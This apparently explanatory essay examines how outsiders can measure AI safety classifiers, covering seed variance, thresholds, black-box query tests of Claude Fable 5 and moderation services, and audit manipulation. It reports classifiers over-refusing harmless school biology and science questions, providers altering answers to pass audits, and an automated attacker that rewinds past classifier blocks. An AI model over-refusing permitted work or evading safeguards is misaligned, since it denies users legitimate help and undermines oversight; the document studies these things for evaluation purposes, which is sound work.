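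At least two of the 35 versions disagreed on 34.2% of the texts, while the average pair disagreed on 8.3%. The overall figure cannot fall as researchers add versions, because one differing result is enough for a text to count. The pairwise figure is a better guide to what might happen if a company retrained its classifier once. When the researchers repeated the experiment with another model and 16 versions, the figures were 23.9% overall and 6.9% for the average pair.

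These texts were harder to classify than ordinary traffic. The reference model got only 58% to 83% of them right, depending on the dataset, so a commercial classifier would probably vary less on everyday requests. But the versions disagreed even about some texts on which every human annotator agreed. In the second set of models, racist texts received conflicting decisions more than twice as often as misogynist or misandrist ones.

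Detecting this kind of variation requires comparing several versions of the classifier, and outsiders can normally query only the one that the company deploys.

Later studies found similar effects in other settings. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) found that the seed affected both overall scores and individual predictions on standard language benchmarks. In the most extreme case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a small chat model trained on the same data scored either 0.73 or 0.82 for harmfulness, depending on the seed. Although this was a chat model, classifiers are trained in much the same way.

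### Setting the threshold

Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for their two classifiers, one for requests and one for answers. They kept the combination that blocked the most jailbreaks within three limits. False positives could rise by at most 0.5% on WildChat conversations with several turns, reach at most 5% on single WildChat questions, and rise by at most 5% on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful.

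The constitution contains none of these limits. A team that cared more about missed attacks could have doubled them and produced a stricter classifier from the same rules, examples and trained models.

Publishing such a limit would help, but it wouldn't determine how often the classifier fires in practice. Cunningham and colleagues set two of their systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. On real Claude traffic, one refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%. The system that refused less was also harder to break, with about half as many serious vulnerabilities per thousand attempts. The difference was in the design, as the older system judged requests and answers separately, while the newer one read each answer together with its request.

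### The August 2026 biology update

Something similar happened in a widely used product when Anthropic retrained its biology classifier in August 2026, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own tests. When Fable 5 launched in June, Anthropic had blocked almost all biology queries so that people could use the model for other things while the company worked on a narrower classifier. Over several weeks, it rewrote the constitution to describe benign uses in detail and asked internal and outside experts to comment.

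A student asking about lab results would probably have got an older model in June and Fable 5 by late August. The taxonomy did not record the change.

This was only loosely a natural experiment, because the constitution, the training data and the trained model all changed together. Anthropic doesn't say whether it also changed the threshold. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the 85% came from each factor.

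Outsiders also can't tell whether the update made the classifier miss more harmful requests. In the invented example, switching from the low threshold to the high one cuts the number of flagged questions from 498 to 80, a drop of 84%, and lets through 28 more harmful questions. Harmful questions are much rarer in real traffic than in that example, so Anthropic's classifier could also have cut its fallbacks by 85% without missing any more harmful requests. If so, at least 85% of the fallbacks under the June classifier were on requests that were not harmful. The 85% figure fits both possibilities, though Anthropic's description of the update favours the second.

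### How much working classifiers differ

Comparisons between classifiers usually report an F1 score, which combines two quantities. Recall is another name for the detection rate. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are harmful. With *TP* for harmful items flagged, *FP* for harmless items flagged and *FN* for harmful items missed,

F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*).

A perfect classifier has an F1 score of 1. In the invented example, the low threshold scores 196/598, or 0.33, and the high threshold scores 140/180, or 0.78, even though the high threshold misses 30 harmful questions and the low one misses two. The score also depends on the mix of test items. With 100 harmless questions instead of 1,000, and the same error rates, both thresholds would score 0.82. F1 is useful for comparing classifiers on the same test, but it doesn't determine which one a company should run.

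In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 safety classifiers on rules taken from more than 150 real policy documents, including social media guidelines, the EU AI Act and financial regulations. For each rule, language models wrote examples that broke it and similar examples that did not. On the finance rules, F1 scores ranged from 0 for three classifiers to 0.90 for one of IBM's Granite Guardian models. Scores also varied widely between categories of harm. The researchers attribute this to gaps in coverage, so a low score may reflect a narrower scope rather than poor detection.

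Two of the classifiers are a closer match for the argument here. Meta bases both Llama Guard 3 and Llama Guard 4 on the MLCommons hazards, but their F1 scores differ widely in places:

| Source of the rules | Llama Guard 3 (8B) | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| GDPR, the EU's data protection law | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| Finance | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Code generation | 0.14 | 0.39 |
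| Cybersecurity | 0.82 | 0.84 |

Someone who knew only that both models follow the MLCommons list might have predicted the last row, but not the first two. NVIDIA offers two versions of its Aegis classifier, Permissive and Defensive, so buyers can tell from the names which is stricter. On the GDPR rules, the Defensive version caught 82% of violations and the Permissive version caught 46%.

Mo and colleagues also tested classifiers before and after training them on the labels in their relabelled collection. They calculated F1 separately for each of the fifteen categories and averaged the results. Before training, nine classifiers scored between 0.01 and 0.41. These low scores are partly unfair, since each model had learned a different set of categories. After training, the eight that the team could retrain, including models from Meta, Google and Alibaba, had similar scores, between 0.63 and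 0.71.

The agreement came from the shared labelled examples, and companies keep such examples private. It also broke down on unfamiliar material, which a classifier in a real product has to process every day. Mo and colleagues had held back two of the nine datasets, and on those, four of the retrained classifiers scored only 0.19 to 0.29. On the simpler question of whether an item was unsafe at all, their F1 ranged from 0.37 to 0.66.

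### A classifier that takes the policy as an input

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, takes a written policy from the operator with each item and reasons about whether the item breaks that policy. Anyone can download the weights of both versions.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes an internal test in which each model received several policies at once. An answer counted as correct only if it was right under every policy. The larger model scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%, compared with 52.2% for OpenAI's internal model, Safety Reasoner. These figures are hard to interpret because OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies. For example, a model that was right 90% of the time on each of seven policies, with independent errors, would score only 48%.

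When a classifier's weights are open, an outside researcher can write a policy, collect examples and measure both error rates directly. They can also reword the policy, move an exception or delete a rule, then count how many decisions change. Because a downloaded copy doesn't change, the results stay valid for that copy. Outsiders can test Anthropic's classifiers, however, only by sending queries to a live service, which the company may adjust between queries.

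Since the training data are private, outsiders still can't trace the model's behavior to the examples that produced it. The model's written reasoning is only a partial substitute. OpenAI warns that it can contain invented material, including language that doesn't match the supplied policy. Some published scores are also hard to reproduce. For example, the larger model's F1 of 0.829 on OpenAI's 2022 moderation dataset was measured on public test items but with internal policies. The weights also don't show how OpenAI moderates its own products, where it uses Safety Reasoner and smaller, faster classifiers.

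OpenAI concedes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. One likely reason is that the labels contain decisions that the written policy leaves out. Another is that specialised training makes a model better at the task.

### How much a detailed definition settles

A defender of published taxonomies could reply that this argument applies only to short definitions. Several pages of published rules with worked examples would leave much less room for classifiers to differ.

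The evidence supports this up to a point. When Weng and colleagues made a policy more lenient, nearly every verdict that changed moved in the intended direction, so clearer wording steers decisions. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) borrows two techniques from American law: standard principles for interpreting a rule, and repeated redrafting to remove ambiguity. Both showed "initial promise" in making language models interpret rules more consistently.

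Worked examples also let outsiders test the classifier. In the invented example, if the company had published one of the 400 wrongly flagged questions as allowed, anyone could have sent it to the low-threshold classifier and seen it flagged. If the company had published one of the 30 missed questions as prohibited, anyone could have sent it to the high-threshold classifier and seen that it was not flagged.

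A classifier can get a few examples right and still have a substantial error rate. If it gets 30 randomly chosen examples right, its error rate on similar items could be nearly 10%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. Published examples are weaker evidence than that, because the company chooses them and can train the classifier on them.

Even a long definition can leave a reader badly wrong about what a classifier will block. Sharma and colleagues' constitution is far more detailed than any company's public taxonomy, and it lists subjects such as school chemistry, metallurgy and batteries as harmless. The classifiers trained on it wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26% of those in GPQA, a set of much harder science questions. The researchers' explanation was that the classifiers could not follow advanced chemistry well enough to see that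 it was harmless, which better drafting would not have fixed, though larger classifiers did better.

Classifiers can disagree even when they share everything except the random seed. Gomez and colleagues trained classifiers with the same data, labels and design, and pairs of them still disagreed on about 8% of difficult texts. A definition alone gives an outsider much less information than the data, labels and design would.

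A detailed definition can therefore settle the clear cases and show which way borderline ones should go, but it can't tell readers how often the classifier makes mistakes. In the invented example, a promise to flag no more than 5% of the harmless questions would rule out the low-threshold classifier, and a promise to catch at least 90% of the harmful ones would rule out the high-threshold one. Either promise would mean little unless the company also said how it had decided which questions were harmful.

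## What can be learned by sending test queries

Outsiders can also write their own questions, label each one as harmful or not by their own judgment, send them to the classifier and compare its decisions with their labels. This needs only black-box access, which for most services means an ordinary account.

For a category such as Anthropic's "bio", a tester would write clearly dangerous requests, ordinary biology questions and borderline items. The borderline items matter most because a classifier that just reacts to alarming words can do well on the other two kinds. XSTest, for example, contains 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous and 200 unsafe ones.

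The tester should settle each item's label before sending anything, so that the classifier's decisions can't influence the labels. The tester then sends each item in a fresh conversation, both to the newer model and to a control, such as an older model with looser safeguards. If the control answers and the newer model refuses, the wording of the item and the tester's software are unlikely to be the cause of the refusal. The tester records the decision, any category name, which model answered, the date and the platform. The tester can calculate the false-positive rate and the miss rate (one minus the detection rate) from these records.

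### Five moderation services

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited five commercial services that detect hateful or toxic text. They sent more than five million queries to the services, which came from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary that makes Perspective API.

The texts came from four public datasets, each with roughly equal numbers of hateful and harmless items. Civil Comments has long, explicit comments and HateXplain has short ones. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) and ToxiGen concentrate on implicit hate, which demeans a group without using slurs. ToxiGen is partly machine-written. Because the services name their categories differently, the researchers chose the categories that best matched each dataset and used the highest score among them. The test therefore measured how well each service detects hate in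 general, not how well it handles each published category.

In this table, the first number is the percentage of harmless texts the service flagged, and the second is the percentage of hateful texts it missed.

| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 8 / 8 | 44 / 20 | 13 / 25 | 7 / 52 |
| Google Natural Language | 58 / 2 | 77 / 4 | 50 / 22 | 39 / 36 |
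| Microsoft Content Moderator | 20 / 28 | 61 / 10 | 32 / 42 | 16 / 64 |
| OpenAI moderation | 17 / 26 | 41 / 9 | 9 / 53 | 6 / 33 |
| Perspective API | 3 / 21 | 42 / 21 | 22 / 55 | 1 / 75 |

One of the paper's numbers for OpenAI's service on ToxiGen is probably wrong. The paper gives its accuracy as 70.3%, but on a balanced dataset that would mean the service missed about 54% of the hateful texts, not 33%.

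Most services missed far more implicit than explicit hate. Google's service flagged too many texts of every kind. It flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless.

Perspective's 75% miss rate on ToxiGen is partly due to the threshold used. Perspective scores a randomly chosen hateful text higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 83% of the time, so a lower threshold would have caught many more hateful texts, but it would also have flagged more harmless ones.

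The audit also tested Jigsaw's own claim that Perspective scores between 0.97 and 0.99 on this same ranking measure. Hartmann and colleagues got 0.97 on Civil Comments, a dataset Jigsaw published, but only 0.70 to 0.83 on the other three datasets. Jigsaw's figure was accurate for text like its own, but a developer with different users could easily have overestimated how well Perspective would perform for them.

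### Finding out what a classifier reacts to

A high false-positive rate for texts about one group doesn't prove bias, because those texts might be harder to judge or have worse labels. Hartmann and colleagues therefore took sentences that mentioned a minority group and replaced only the group's name with that of a dominant group, so any difference in score between the two versions had to come from the name. With 34 pairs of terms, they made 25,738 sentence pairs from templates and 9,190 from real posts.

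Most terms for minority groups raised the score. Terms for LGBTQIA+ people raised it on every service, and "gay" raised it by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Terms for Latino people usually scored slightly lower than "white". OpenAI's service seemed the least biased, which fits with the company's earlier work on bias.

The team then used a method called SHAP on the texts that the services had misjudged. SHAP hides different words in a sentence, sends the altered versions to the service and calculates how much each word contributed to the score. On ToxiGen, "gay" and "muslim" were among the words that contributed most to OpenAI's false alarms, and "lucky" and "health" were among those that contributed most to its misses. The analysis took over a million queries, and two of the services needed two weeks of continuous requests.

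Two of the researchers read 928 false alarms and 1,086 misses. For every service except Perspective, 15% to 27% of the false alarms were neutral sentences that mentioned a group. Implicit hate accounted for 19% to 28% of each service's misses.

Outsiders can use test queries to find uneven treatment, and part of its cause, without seeing any training data. OpenAI's and Perspective's services were free to query and returned a score for each text. Scores make this testing much easier, since a small bias can shift a score without changing the decision. Claude's refusals include no score, so a tester would see a bias only where it pushed a request over the threshold.

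### A benchmark made with Nvidia

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis compared a larger group of safety classifiers, which it calls "guardrail models", in its 2026 *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*. The company made the benchmark in partnership with Nvidia and included Nvidia's Nemotron classifiers in the tests, but says it carried out the analysis independently.

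Every classifier judged the same 7,232 prompts: 5,083 real messages to a public chatbot from ToxicChat, 1,699 prompts from WildGuardTest and 450 from XSTest. The headline score is an average of the three F1 scores, and separate charts show the share of unsafe prompts caught and the share of safe prompts allowed.

Artificial Analysis reduced every output to "safe" or "unsafe", so its benchmark can't show whether a classifier that lists privacy among its categories detects privacy violations. Some of the models need a written policy, so Artificial Analysis wrote policies for them. Its policy for Google's ShieldGemma covered more than the four categories Google advertises, so some of ShieldGemma's misses may be in categories Google never claimed to cover. The full text of these policies is public, so anyone can repeat the test on the downloadable models or try a different policy.

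The test data are public too, so developers could have trained or tuned their models on them. The Allen Institute for AI, for instance, made both WildGuardTest and WildGuard, one of the classifiers in the comparison.

### Testing Claude Fable 5 with exam questions

Claude is harder to test because outsiders can reach its classifiers only through the whole product. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small test, shows how a control helps. It lists no author or organisation, so its figures are useful only for illustrating the design.

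The test used 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge exam, with 15 from each of eight subjects. Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 got the same questions through the same software.

| Subject | Why the tester chose it | Blocked on Fable 5, of 15 | Blocked on Opus 4.8, of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-school mathematics | No link to any harm category | 0 | 0 |
| Philosophy | No link to any harm category | 0 | 0 |
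| Econometrics | No link to any harm category | 0 | 0 |
| High-school biology | Harmless but close to one | 15 | 0 |
| College chemistry | Harmless but close to one | 9 | 0 |
| College medicine | Harmless but close to one | 8 | 0 |
| Virology | Likely target of the classifier | 11 | 0 |
| Computer security | Likely target of the classifier | 0 | 0 |

On Fable 5, 43 questions (36%) were blocked, including one about natural selection in giraffes. None were blocked on Opus 4.8, so neither the questions nor the software can explain the result. This comparison can't rule out that Fable 5 itself declined some questions, but a classifier is a much more likely explanation because Anthropic had deliberately blocked almost all biology at launch.

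The test results are weak evidence for the write-up's conclusion that the classifier "fires harder" on school biology than on virology. The classifier blocked all 15 school biology questions and 11 of the 15 virology questions, but a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in ten if it blocked both subjects equally often. The questions were also the first 15 in each subject, not a random sample.

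### The score that fell from 93% to 56%

Vals AI, a company that benchmarks AI models, tested Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports a score of 93.18%, with Opus 4.8 answering the questions that Fable 5 refused. When Vals AI counted each refusal as a wrong answer, the score was 55.56%, according to The Batch.

The drop therefore shows how often the system refused, not how much science Fable 5 knows. The first figure doesn't measure Fable 5 alone either, because it includes Opus 4.8's answers to the questions Fable 5 refused. Those substitutions barely affected the total, since Opus 4.8 scores 92.42% on its own in Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*.

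The two scores are enough to estimate the refusal rate. Vals AI asks each question in two ways, which makes 396 answers. The combined system got 369 right, and Fable 5 got 220 right without help, so Opus 4.8 must have supplied the other 149 correct answers. Either model could have given the 27 wrong answers. Fable 5 therefore refused between 149 and 176 of the 396 (38% to 44%). If all the questions were harmless, that would also be the false-positive rate on this test.

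Refusal rates on other tests were very different. Artificial Analysis (2026), which helped Anthropic evaluate the model before release, found that Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of tasks across the ten tests in its main index. The Batch reports a rate of about 35% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of long practical tasks. On Vals AI's overall index, counting refusals as failures lowered the score by only 0.22 points, from 75.14% to 74.92%, but averages like these can be low even if the model is almost unusable in one subject.

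Even the tester's software can change the result. LatchBio's *When It Answers, Fable 5.1 Is Strong* describes 10,552 runs on biology tasks with the next model, Fable 5.1. On one benchmark, the model refused 49.3% of the time in a program called Pi and 16.8% of the time in Anthropic's Claude Code. With Claude Opus 5, the refusal rate was mostly higher in Claude Code. The instructions and files that each program adds may be part of the reason, because Anthropic's classifiers check everything the model reads.

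In LatchBio's biosecurity tests, most refusals came almost instantly, which suggests that a classifier blocked the request before the model started work. In its other tests, most refusals came after the model had begun its analysis, and 40% of those came after it had opened a particular kind of biological data file. The task descriptions alone may have looked harmless, in which case a tester who sent only the descriptions would have missed these refusals.

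### How many items a test needs

Suppose a tester sends *n* randomly chosen harmful items and the classifier catches them all. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. By convention, the 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a classifier catches all n harmful items in a test, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 100 items and no misses, the miss rate could still be 3%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 items with no misses, or about 15,000 in total for Anthropic's five categories.

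A single miss makes the task considerably harder.

| Misses | 95% upper bound on the miss rate | Items needed for a bound of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10.5/*n* | 10,500 |

Each of the five bounds also has its own 5% risk of being wrong. A tester who wants 95% confidence in all five at once needs about 4,600 items per category, or 23,000 in total, again with no misses.

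Public test sets are much smaller than this. About 7% of the ToxicChat prompts in the Nvidia-backed benchmark, or roughly 360, are toxic. A classifier that caught all of them could still miss up to 0.8% of similar messages, and that upper limit would be higher for any single category.

The formula also applies to false positives. In the exam test, Fable 5 blocked none of the 45 questions on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. If those had been a random sample, the false-positive rate on such questions could still have been almost 7%.

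Sending 15,000 requests of 200 tokens each would cost $30 at Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, plus the cost of any answers. Writing the items is the hard part because the formula assumes that they are independent, and 3,000 rewordings of 30 questions provide much less evidence than 3,000 separate questions.

The bound also holds only for the kind of items that the tester sampled. Amazon's service missed 8% of the hateful texts in Civil Comments and 52% of those in ToxiGen, and testing more Civil Comments texts would not have revealed the second figure. The bound does not apply to people who are trying to get past the classifier. At a miss rate of 0.1%, a person who made 3,000 varied attempts could expect about three to succeed, and people who learn from each refusal can succeed more often than that.

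### Traffic, labels and dangerous material

Outsiders don't see what real users send, so they can't measure the base rate. Test items are also a poor guide to how often the classifier fires in real use. Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on 8% of its tasks and Anthropic reported them in under 5% of sessions, but exam questions contain far more advanced science than ordinary conversations.

Even careful testers can have wrong labels in their datasets. Hartmann and colleagues used only texts on which at least three annotators agreed, but when they read a sample of the services' apparent errors, they judged 13% of Perspective's "false alarms" and 10% of OpenAI's to be hateful after all. Because Anthropic blocks some dual-use biology on purpose, it is safest to report results for dual-use items separately.

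Some test items are hard to obtain legally or safely. Anyone can download a hate-speech dataset, but possessing images of child sexual abuse is a crime in most countries, even for research. Three thousand realistic questions about making biological weapons would be dangerous to write, store or share, and few people could judge whether they were realistic. Outsiders can therefore measure false positives fairly well in nearly every category, but they are much less likely to be able to measure the miss rate in the most dangerous ones.

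Testers can also count only the interventions they can see. When Anthropic's safeguard for AI development was still invisible, Zvi saw many confident claims on Twitter that it must affect far more than the 0.03% of traffic that the company expected. Outsiders could not check those claims by counting refusals, because the safeguard did not produce any.

### Results that go out of date

Hartmann and colleagues ran their main experiments in spring 2024 and got consistent results when they repeated them that summer. OpenAI's next moderation model is dated 26 September 2024, about five weeks after their last queries, so when the study appeared in 2025, its figures for OpenAI described an older model.

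Claude's classifiers have changed more quickly. Mercor, which runs benchmarks of professional work, tested Fable 5 at its launch in June 2026 and again when it returned in July with an additional cyber classifier. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that the model's score on its software engineering test fell by roughly 10 points, to 54.8%. Nearly all of the loss was in debugging from production-style data, where the score dropped from 69.67% to 50.33%. On a separate test of professional office tasks, the model solved 243 of 480, down from 246.

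This pattern fits Anthropic's warning that the new classifier would flag more harmless coding and debugging requests. Mercor's scores show that a product can change substantially under the same name, but they can't prove that the classifier caused the whole drop, since they measure completed tasks and not refusals.

Two copies of the same model can have different classifiers on the same day. Anthropic released its August biology update on its own platforms first, with the versions on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds to follow. A test result therefore needs a date and a platform. The best way to detect later changes is to send the same set of queries every week or month, along with a few new ones.

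### When the service recognises the tester

A company could treat testers differently from everyone else. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) points out that regulators usually have to announce an audit in advance, which gives the company time to prepare. The paper cites as precedents inconsistencies in data that Meta gave to researchers and differences in Facebook's recommendation algorithm before and during a study. Neither case involved an AI safety classifier, and neither shows that Meta intended to deceive anyone.

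Companies openly vary their safeguards by account. Anthropic runs a verification programme for people who do defensive cyber work with its Opus models, and OpenAI has a special access programme for the life sciences. A tester with an approved account might get fewer refusals than the public without anyone intending to mislead.

Most of the theory of manipulated audits concerns fairness. The usual measure is demographic parity, the difference between two groups in how often they get a particular decision, such as having a post removed by a moderation service.

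*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proves that an auditor who has only one interface to the system cannot detect manipulation that brings the result within the required limit. The company knows which queries come from the auditor and can alter just enough answers to pass.

A provider may need to alter only a few answers to pass an audit dishonestly. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) gives the minimum number. Suppose a service removes posts from one group 15 percentage points more often than posts from another, and the limit is 10 points. In an audit with 500 posts from each group, changing one answer moves that group's rate by 0.2 points, so 25 changes are enough. If the smaller group has only 100 posts, changing five of its answers is enough.

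A company could also behave honestly during an audit and change its model afterwards. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the company must keep giving the same answers to the queries the auditor has already sent, but can change all the others. If the model is flexible enough to produce any pattern of answers, the auditor can infer nothing about the other answers from the ones it has seen. Before an audit, the parity measure could lie anywhere between −1 and 1, a range of 2. After an auditor has queried a tenth of all possible inputs from each group, the company can still move the measure within a range of 1.8.

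No method of choosing queries therefore beats random sampling against such a model. The researchers proved a similar result for models that can memorise a limited number of answers and stay accurate elsewhere. In their experiments on three small or medium-sized tables of data, more flexible models left more room for manipulation, which agreed with the theory. They didn't test language models, but those are far more flexible than the models in the experiments. Someone testing a safety classifier needs new items, because resending the old ones can't expose a company that has preserved its classifier's answers to them.

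Garcia Bourrée and colleagues studied whether auditors can use their own labelled examples to catch a company that alters its answers to look fair. If the company knows the examples, it can always choose answers that look both fair and honest. Keeping the examples private helps because the company will get some of them wrong when it alters its answers, and the auditor can detect the manipulation if there are too many errors.

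Every AI company can download MMLU, GPQA and the datasets in the Nvidia-backed benchmark, so tests built on them don't offer this protection. Private test items may stop being private the first time a tester sends them to a model. When Fable 5 launched, users had to let Anthropic keep their prompts and the model's outputs for 30 days. According to The Batch, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a set of abstract reasoning tests, declined to expose its private questions on those terms.

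Private labels are also less useful for checking a detection rate than for checking fairness. If a classifier misses 2% of harmful items, the company can get a perfect score on a test of 3,000 harmful items by blocking another 60, perhaps by running a slower and better classifier on the tester's account. Comparing the answers with the true labels would not reveal the change, because all 60 altered answers would be correct.

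The better defence is a second source of answers. A tester can send the same items from ordinary accounts that the company has no reason to recognise, then compare the decisions. Checks like this don't have to cover the whole test. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* gives the chance of catching a company that alters *m* of *n* answers, when the auditor has planted *k* check items and recognises an altered one with probability *q*:

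1 − (1 − *qm*/*n*)^*k*.

If the company alters 20 answers in 1,000 and the auditor always recognises an altered answer to a check item, the auditor has a 64% chance of detecting the tampering with 50 check items and a 98% chance with 200. This works only if the company can't tell the check items from the rest.

*Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) lists other defences, such as hiding the audit queries among many others, and points out that they all assume the auditor is honest. A company could work with an auditor who reports false results. Publishing the items and the raw decisions after a test would help, because other people could repeat it, but those items could no longer be used as a secret test.

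### Protecting people who test in good faith

To a provider, a tester who sends thousands of harmful requests looks like an attacker. OpenAI tells developers that if an organisation's requests to GPT-5 repeatedly reach high risk levels, it will get errors and a warning email, and will lose access to the model if the requests continue, usually after seven days. OpenAI can also block an individual user of a developer's product, and says it currently has no way to reverse this. Anthropic now charges for early refusals in some categories to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, so honest testers of those categories are charged too.

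*Position: A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* argues that fear of suspension or legal action discourages independent research. It proposes that the main AI developers commit to a safe harbour, a promise not to punish people who test in good faith. Several companies have access programmes for researchers, but according to the paper these are a poor substitute because they represent a limited range of people, lack funding and aren't independent of the company. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a policy brief on the same work, says that none of the seven developers it assessed offered comprehensive protection. In a talk on the proposal, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, the speaker said that researchers without connections to the leading labs were the most fearful, and that some people had already lost their accounts.

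Security researchers who look for flaws in ordinary software are better protected than AI researchers. Many companies promise not to pursue them, and American law has some exceptions for their work. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* explains that the US Copyright Office acknowledged that AI research lacks similar protection but didn't create an exemption. Some AI research could still break the ban on circumventing digital locks or the main American anti-hacking law. The risk is greater when the purpose isn't security, which could matter to someone who studies bias. But sending ordinary questions through a paid account doesn't circumvent a digital lock, so the company's terms of service are the more immediate concern for most query tests.

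In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that connects businesses with security researchers, published a standard safe harbour for AI testing. SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026) describes it as a shared framework that gives researchers clear authorisation and legal protection. SecurityBrief UK's *HackerOne launches safe harbour to protect AI testers* (2026) reports that it extends a similar framework for software, which HackerOne introduced in 2022 and says many organisations have adopted. Such a framework protects testers only at companies that sign up to it.

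Whether testers must register their accounts first affects how much tests under a safe harbour can prove. If they must, the company knows whose queries to treat differently. If they can test from ordinary accounts and claim protection afterwards, the company can't single them out, but its automatic systems may suspend their accounts before they finish. A workable scheme would have to let people test without registering and restore their accounts quickly once they explain what they were doing.

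## What model cards and system cards add

Outside testers can't see what real users send or safely write thousands of realistic questions about weapons. A company that runs a classifier can do both, so its own reports could fill the biggest gaps in outside testing. These reports are usually model cards, which describe a single model, or system cards, which describe a model together with its safeguards.

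In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Margaret Mitchell, Simone Wu and colleagues proposed that every released model come with a short document stating its intended uses, test data and error rates. The card would also report results by group, such as age or skin type, because an average can hide a high error rate for some people. One of their two example cards compared two versions of Perspective API's toxicity classifier on comments that mentioned different identity groups.

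System cards for 2026 models are far longer, but the cyber chapter of the Claude Fable 5 system card gives no classifier results by language or user group.

### What the Claude cards report

The cyber classifiers have their own chapter in the cards for Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1.

| | Fable 5, June 2026 | Fable 5.1, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 407 of 410 exploit-writing attempts | Charted; the classifiers "fully saturate" the test |
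| False-positive rate | None for the classifiers | Charted for defensive cyber work |
| Results by harm category | No | Combined, with vulnerability finding shown separately |
| Test-set size | 410 attempts | Not in the text |
| Source of labels | Every task asks for an exploit | A language model, for samples of real traffic |
| Threshold | No | No, only "a wider safety margin" |
| Outside replication of these rates | None reported | None reported |

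The most useful result in the June card comes from ExploitBench, because Anthropic gave both the count and the total. In this test, a model receives a vulnerable build of the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser and tries to write a working exploit. The classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts (99.3%). If the attempts were independent, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate would be about 1.9%. But they covered only 41 vulnerabilities, with ten attempts at each, all in the same software. If each vulnerability counted as a single observation, the upper bound would be about 7% even with no misses.

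The classifiers also took an average of 27 turns to flag an attempt. The card doesn't show how much of the exploit the model had written by then.

The June card also reports how often Fable 5 refused harmless prompts on sensitive subjects, which is not the same as the classifiers' false-positive rate. The prompts covered 16 policy areas and seven languages, and Fable 5 refused 0.01% of them when developers' tools sent them without extra instructions. The classifiers were on, but so was model switching, so a prompt that a classifier flagged and Opus 4.8 then answered presumably didn't count as refused. In the small exam test described earlier, which counted blocks on Fable 5 itself, 36% of the questions were blocked.

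A comparison in the same chapter supports this reading. On harmful prompts in the same policy areas, Fable 5 gave a harmless response 96.94% of the time. Mythos 5, the same model without the classifiers, did so 97.09% of the time, a difference within the margin of error. The classifiers therefore had no measurable effect on these prompts, probably because most of the prompts concerned subjects the new classifiers don't cover.

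The September card gives better information on false positives, but its samples need careful interpretation. To test how well the classifiers detect vulnerability finding, Anthropic took real conversations that its monitoring probes had flagged and had a language model grade them. The test therefore excluded harmful conversations that the probes missed. Suppose there were 1,000 harmful conversations, the probes flagged 800, and the classifiers blocked 792 of those. The measured detection rate would be 99%. If the classifiers also missed the other 200, which is plausible when both systems rely on similar probes, the true rate would be 79%.

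For defensive coding, Anthropic sampled cyber-related traffic from two Opus models and kept the sessions that a language model labeled "purely defensive". This leaves out mixed sessions, where a classifier is most likely to make mistakes. The language model and the classifier also apply the same company's policy, so if both make the same mistake in applying it, the error counts as a correct decision.

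The policy changed between the two cards. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which Fable 5's classifiers were meant to block. Part of the fall in block rates that Anthropic charts for this work therefore comes from a change in what counts as harmful, and is not evidence about the classifiers' accuracy.

Anthropic also measured evasion, using an automated attacker built from a version of Opus 4.7 trained to help without refusing. The attacker had up to 400 turns per task and could rewind whenever a classifier blocked it. It completed 5% of its tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 and 73% on Opus 4.7. For the September card, Anthropic removed two tasks, added seven, replaced the grader and reran the older models. Its conclusion that Fable 5.1 is about as robust as Fable 5 is therefore based on the same test for both models, but readers can't compare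 the new results with the 5% reported in June.

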